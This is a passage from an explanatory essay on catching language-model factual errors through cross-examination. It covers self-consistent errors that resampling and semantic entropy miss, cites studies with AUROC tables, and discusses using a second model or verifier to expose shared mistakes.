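| When did Ingrid Falk receive her doctorate? | 1986 | 1971 |
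| When did she publish her first paper? | 1984 | 1969 |
| How old was she when she won a prize in 1990? | 30 | 44 |
| Conflict with the claim | none | all three answers |
| Verdict | accept | reject |

In the shared session, the examinee works out her age from its earlier claim that she was born in 1960, and picks dates to fit. The three answers agree with the claim, but they aren't independent evidence for it. In the separate sessions, the examinee answers from what it has learned, and the answers conflict with the claim. If she was 44 in 1990, she was born in 1945 or 1946. The other two answers would mean that someone born in 1960 published at nine and received a doctorate at eleven.

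The examiner next checks for a mistake about the doctorate. In the shared session it could ask, "Was that an honorary degree?" In a fresh session it has to name Ingrid Falk again, and it should leave out the date, which could lead the examinee to agree. It could ask "Which degrees does the chemist Ingrid Falk hold, and when did she receive each?" rather than "Did Ingrid Falk receive her doctorate in 1971?"

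Suppose the examinee had correctly claimed that she was born in 1946, but in a separate session said she received her doctorate in 1961, when she would have been about fifteen. It might have avoided this slip if it had seen its earlier claim. The examiner can check by asking about the doctorate in two more fresh sessions. If both answers are 1971, the 1961 answer was probably a slip and the claim about her birth year can stand.

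## Errors that a model repeats consistently

The main objection to cross-examination is that a model can be wrong without ever contradicting itself. Separate sessions stop an examinee from fitting its answers to its claim, but they don't help if it gives the same false answer in every session.

Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) give an example of such a self-consistent error in *The Detectability Gap*. They asked a model three times which sport Masahito Noto plays, and it answered "baseball" each time, but he plays football. When they asked who composed *The Mission*, a model answered "various", "James Horner" and "The Doors", but the composer was Ennio Morricone. Resampling would flag the second mistake but not the first.

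### Fifteen samples that all agree

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, define self-consistent errors strictly. They record the model's greedy answer, which it gives when it always picks the most likely next word, and then ask the same question 15 more times with some randomness. They call a wrong greedy answer a self-consistent error if all 15 samples have the same meaning as that answer, and an inconsistent error if even one differs.

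In tests of five Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and four Llama models with 1 to 70 billion on TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. So a larger model is wrong less often, but resampling can catch a smaller share of its remaining errors.

The causes are unclear. Tan and colleagues suggest common misconceptions in the training text or biases from later training, but they tested neither. Some errors may also have become consistent because a larger model repeated one wrong answer where a smaller one had given several, but the totals can't show whether this happened.

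Reasoning before answering may also make errors more consistent. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. For each problem, he calculated the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers are the same:

Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is the number of those that give the answer a. If a model gives five wrong answers, three of them "12" and two "15", the result is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (5 × 4) = 0.4.

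Turning reasoning on raised this figure in all ten comparisons, typically by about 0.13. It also cut the share of problems that the models got wrong more than half the time from 37% to 14%. With reasoning on, the models therefore made fewer errors but repeated them more. The problems were mathematics or multiple-choice questions, so the result may not carry over to factual recall.

### How semantic entropy does on these errors

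Semantic entropy is a common way to score resampled answers. A program groups the answers by meaning and calculates

SE = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of answers in each group. Ten answers with the same meaning score 0, a 7–3 split scores 0.61, and ten different answers score 2.30. A high score suggests an error.

Tan and colleagues tested it on two sets of answers for each model and dataset. One set mixed correct answers with self-consistent errors, and the other mixed them with inconsistent errors. The table gives AUROC:

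| Model | SciQ, self-consistent | SciQ, inconsistent | TriviaQA, self-consistent | TriviaQA, inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Mistral-12B | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.91 |

Six of the eight scores for self-consistent errors are below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. These errors hardly vary from sample to sample, but some correct answers vary, which makes those answers look more suspicious than the errors.

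Part of this result follows from the definition, because a measure of variation can't detect errors that were selected for not varying. Darshan and colleagues examined this problem in their own data, using a looser definition in which an error counts as repeated if at least two of three samples agree. When they measured disagreement between the answers, which is nearly what the definition itself uses, the AUROC was 0.35–0.46 lower for repeated errors than for other errors. When they instead measured how much the wording or meaning of the full responses varied, the gap shrank to 0.08–0.29. It remained in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, so repeated errors do seem harder to detect.

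By this looser definition, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B repeated 59–77% of their errors, while Dream, which generates text by a different method, repeated 16–30%. The share of errors that resampling misses therefore depends heavily on the model.

Semantic entropy also does poorly on questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that it scores 0.58 on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of such questions.

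The other detectors that Tan and colleagues tried also did worse on self-consistent errors, though none fell as far. One of them prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is true or false, and uses the probability of "true" as the score. Its AUROC on self-consistent errors was 0.53–0.75, higher than that of semantic entropy in seven of the eight cases. This result is mildly encouraging for cross-examination because it suggests that a different question can reveal an error that repeating the original question doesn't.

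### Would connected questions expose them?

Tan and colleagues did not test cross-examination, so their results don't show that it fails on self-consistent errors. An examiner could ask which clubs Masahito Noto has played for. If the examinee names a football club, that answer contradicts its claim that he plays baseball, even if it would repeat the claim every time it was asked.

But the examinee may have answered "baseball" only because it associates Japanese athletes with baseball, and for the same reason it may name a baseball team. Both answers are then wrong in a matching way, and no contradiction appears. (This differs from the octahedron examination, where the answers did conflict and the examiner missed it.)

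Asking more questions helps only if the answers don't all fail together. Suppose each of three connected questions has a 40% chance of exposing a false claim. If the chances are independent, at least one question exposes it

1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78%

of the time. If the examinee either knows all three facts or gets all three wrong, the figure stays at 40%. An examiner should therefore ask about facts that the examinee probably learned from different sources, such as Noto's clubs, the stadiums he has played in and his teammates' careers, though even these may share a mistake.

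The simplest related question is whether the opposite of a claim is true. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open-weight models on pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both claims contradicts itself, but a model that accepts only the false one is wrong without contradicting itself.

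One study looked at false claims that two models both accepted, after correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes. Both models also accepted the true opposite in 30–78% of these cases, depending on the dataset. In the rest, at least one model rejected the true opposite, so it was consistently wrong. Asking about the opposite therefore exposes many errors but misses many others, and it would probably miss more in a model trained to be consistent.

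Rewording the question has a similar limit, because a model repeats some errors under every wording. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) separates answers that change with the prompt from those that don't. The uncertainty-based detectors it tested were much better at telling these two groups apart than at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Some evidence suggests that connected facts contain information that resampling misses. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) started with facts that a model had answered correctly in all 30 samples. They asked it about eight or so neighbouring facts for each one, then added misleading statements from other speakers to the prompt. Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell by 29% on roughly the third of facts whose neighbours it knew worst, and by 18% on those whose neighbours it knew best. The other three models showed the same pattern.

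Two answers that look equally certain under resampling can differ in how accurately the model answers questions about the surrounding facts. However, this test covered only correct answers, and computing its score requires the right answers to all the neighbouring questions, so it can't serve as an error detector. The test also points to a risk for cross-examination, where an examiner could easily reject a true claim because the examinee answers every question around it badly.

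Consistency isn't a sign that a model is reliable. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, produce something with a given property and then judge whether it had that property. The models that contradicted themselves less often also repeated more medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. Ten models are too few to explain why, but the result is a reason not to choose an examinee for its consistency and then treat a lack of contradictions as evidence that its answers are correct.

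### When a model knows the facts but fails the question

Some errors persist even though the model has learned the facts that would refute them. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) presents Scientist QA, a benchmark of 2,925 questions that test for such errors. Each question describes a scientist in terms that fit two people, then adds a fact that rules one out. The model has to choose between the two names.

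In one example, the description fits both Albert Einstein and Edward Witten until the last sentence, which says that the scientist never received the Nobel Prize in Physics, so the answer is Witten. Hu and colleagues also asked, in separate conversations, whether each man had received the prize. A model that answers both questions correctly has the information it needs to rule out Einstein, but it may still choose him.

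Hu and colleagues tested four models, each with two levels of reasoning. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%, and in 36–80% of the errors the model had answered both separate questions correctly. When the prompt included profiles of the two scientists, six of the eight combinations of model and reasoning level made no mistakes. Hu and colleagues think that a strong association, such as the one between a famous physicist and the Nobel Prize, can override the sentence that rules the person out. A preference for famous names doesn't explain the errors, because models did better when the wrong candidate was the more famous one.

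Resampling barely detects errors that a model repeats consistently. On answers from Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.53 and SelfCheckGPT 0.58. Detectors that use the model's internal activations reached 0.57–0.66. A checker that could compare the answers with the scientists' full profiles reached 0.99, so the errors are easy to find with a good source.

Nobody seems to have tested cross-examination on Scientist QA. Hu and colleagues used the separate questions to find out why models fail, and left it to future work to check answers against separately obtained facts. But their published counts are detailed enough to estimate how well a very simple examiner would do. In a new session, this examiner asks only whether the chosen scientist has the property that the description rules out. If the model chose Einstein and now answers that he received the Nobel Prize, the examiner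 rejects the choice.

The last three columns are calculated from those counts:

| Model | Wrong answers | Errors caught | Right answers rejected | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 2.5% | 85% | 2% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 3.1% | 83% | 1% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.2% | 75% | 7% | 41% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.3% | 78% | 6% | 58% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 69% | 9% | 47% |
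| GPT-5.2, low | 11.8% | 80% | 7% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.9% | 70% | 6% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 85% | 29% | 63% |

A single question would have caught 69–85% of the errors, and in seven of the eight set-ups it would have rejected fewer than one in ten right answers. The exception is DeepSeek without reasoning, which answered yes about both scientists in 835 of the 2,925 cases and so contradicted many of its correct choices. An open question, such as "Which major prizes has Witten received?", might avoid some of these false alarms.

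These results probably overstate how well cross-examination works. Each question depends on one fact, which the description identifies, so the examiner doesn't have to work out what to ask. An ordinary claim like "Masahito Noto plays baseball" contains no clue to which question would expose the mistake. The estimate also can't be compared directly with the scores for resampling, because those come from a different model.

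Still, the Scientist QA results show that questioning can work well when resampling does poorly. Its success depends on whether the model knows the connected facts. The models in the table usually know them, but an examinee that has guessed Noto's sport may not.

### Asking a second model

Another reply to the objection is that a different model may not make the same mistake. Tan and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, and it consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them.

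That figure is low, but it comes from one pair of models, and the second is five times the size of the first. Llama probably answered many of the questions correctly, which would lower the overlap even if the two models make the same mistakes when both are wrong.

When two language models both answer a question incorrectly, they often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on two large collections of multiple-choice answers. In one, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In the other, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

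The two findings are compatible. Suppose a second model correctly answers 70% of the questions the first model got wrong and repeats the first model's mistake on a third of the rest. The two models then give the same wrong answer on only 10% of those questions. Open-ended questions also allow many more wrong answers than multiple-choice questions do, so two models should less often give the same one by chance.

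Errors shared between models can still be a serious problem in specialised fields. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that, on a test of Colombian law, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The best single model was right on 90.5% of the questions. A majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

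#### Family or accuracy?

A common recommendation is to choose the second model from another family, meaning another developer's series. Gorbett and colleagues show why this may help less than one would expect. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

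If two models each accept 20% of false claims and the correlation between their errors is 0.36, both will accept about 9.8% of false claims (0.04 + 0.36 × 0.16). Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using a second model that accepts only 10% of false claims reduces it to 6.3%.

The two correlations in this example are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured for pairs of models from the same family and from different families. They used a simple trained classifier to read the models' verdicts from their internal activations. The share of false claims that both models accepted was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another type of classifier, it was slightly higher across families (8.9%, against 8.4% within them). Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair matters far more than whether the models belong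 to the same family.

#### The verifier comparison

Tan and colleagues also used a second model to improve detection. They give the question and the first model's answer to this verifier and read its hidden states, the internal activations it computes while processing the text. A small classifier, trained on answers with known labels, turns these into an error score. The final score combines it with a similar score from the first model:

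score = (1 − λ) × own score + λ × verifier's score

The weight λ was the one that worked best on separate validation data. Using only Qwen2.5-7B's own hidden states to detect its self-consistent errors on SciQ gave an AUROC of 0.825.

| Verifier | Family | λ | Verifier alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | same | 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | different | 0.50 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
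| Qwen2.5-72B | same | 1.00 | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | different | 0.85 | 0.874 | 0.879 |

Every verifier helped, even those smaller than the model they checked. Increasing the verifier's size from 3 billion to about 70 billion parameters added roughly 0.03 to the combined score, while switching model families added about 0.01. Tan and colleagues recommend a larger verifier from a different family. The table supports the advice about size better than that about family, because a difference of 0.01 on one dataset could be chance.

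The verifier sends no questions to the first model, so the comparison can't show whether a second model would be a good cross-examiner. Some of the gain from a larger verifier may come from its ability to answer more questions correctly, the same confound as when ChatGPT examined LLaMA. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) also uses no questions, and instead measures how improbable the first model's answer is under a second model, which requires no labelled examples.

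The examiner could also put its questions about Noto's clubs to a second model in a separate session. If the examinee names a baseball team and the second model names a football club, the examiner can investigate a conflict that it would never have found by questioning the examinee alone. The conflict doesn't show that the examinee contradicted itself, and the second model may be the one that is wrong.
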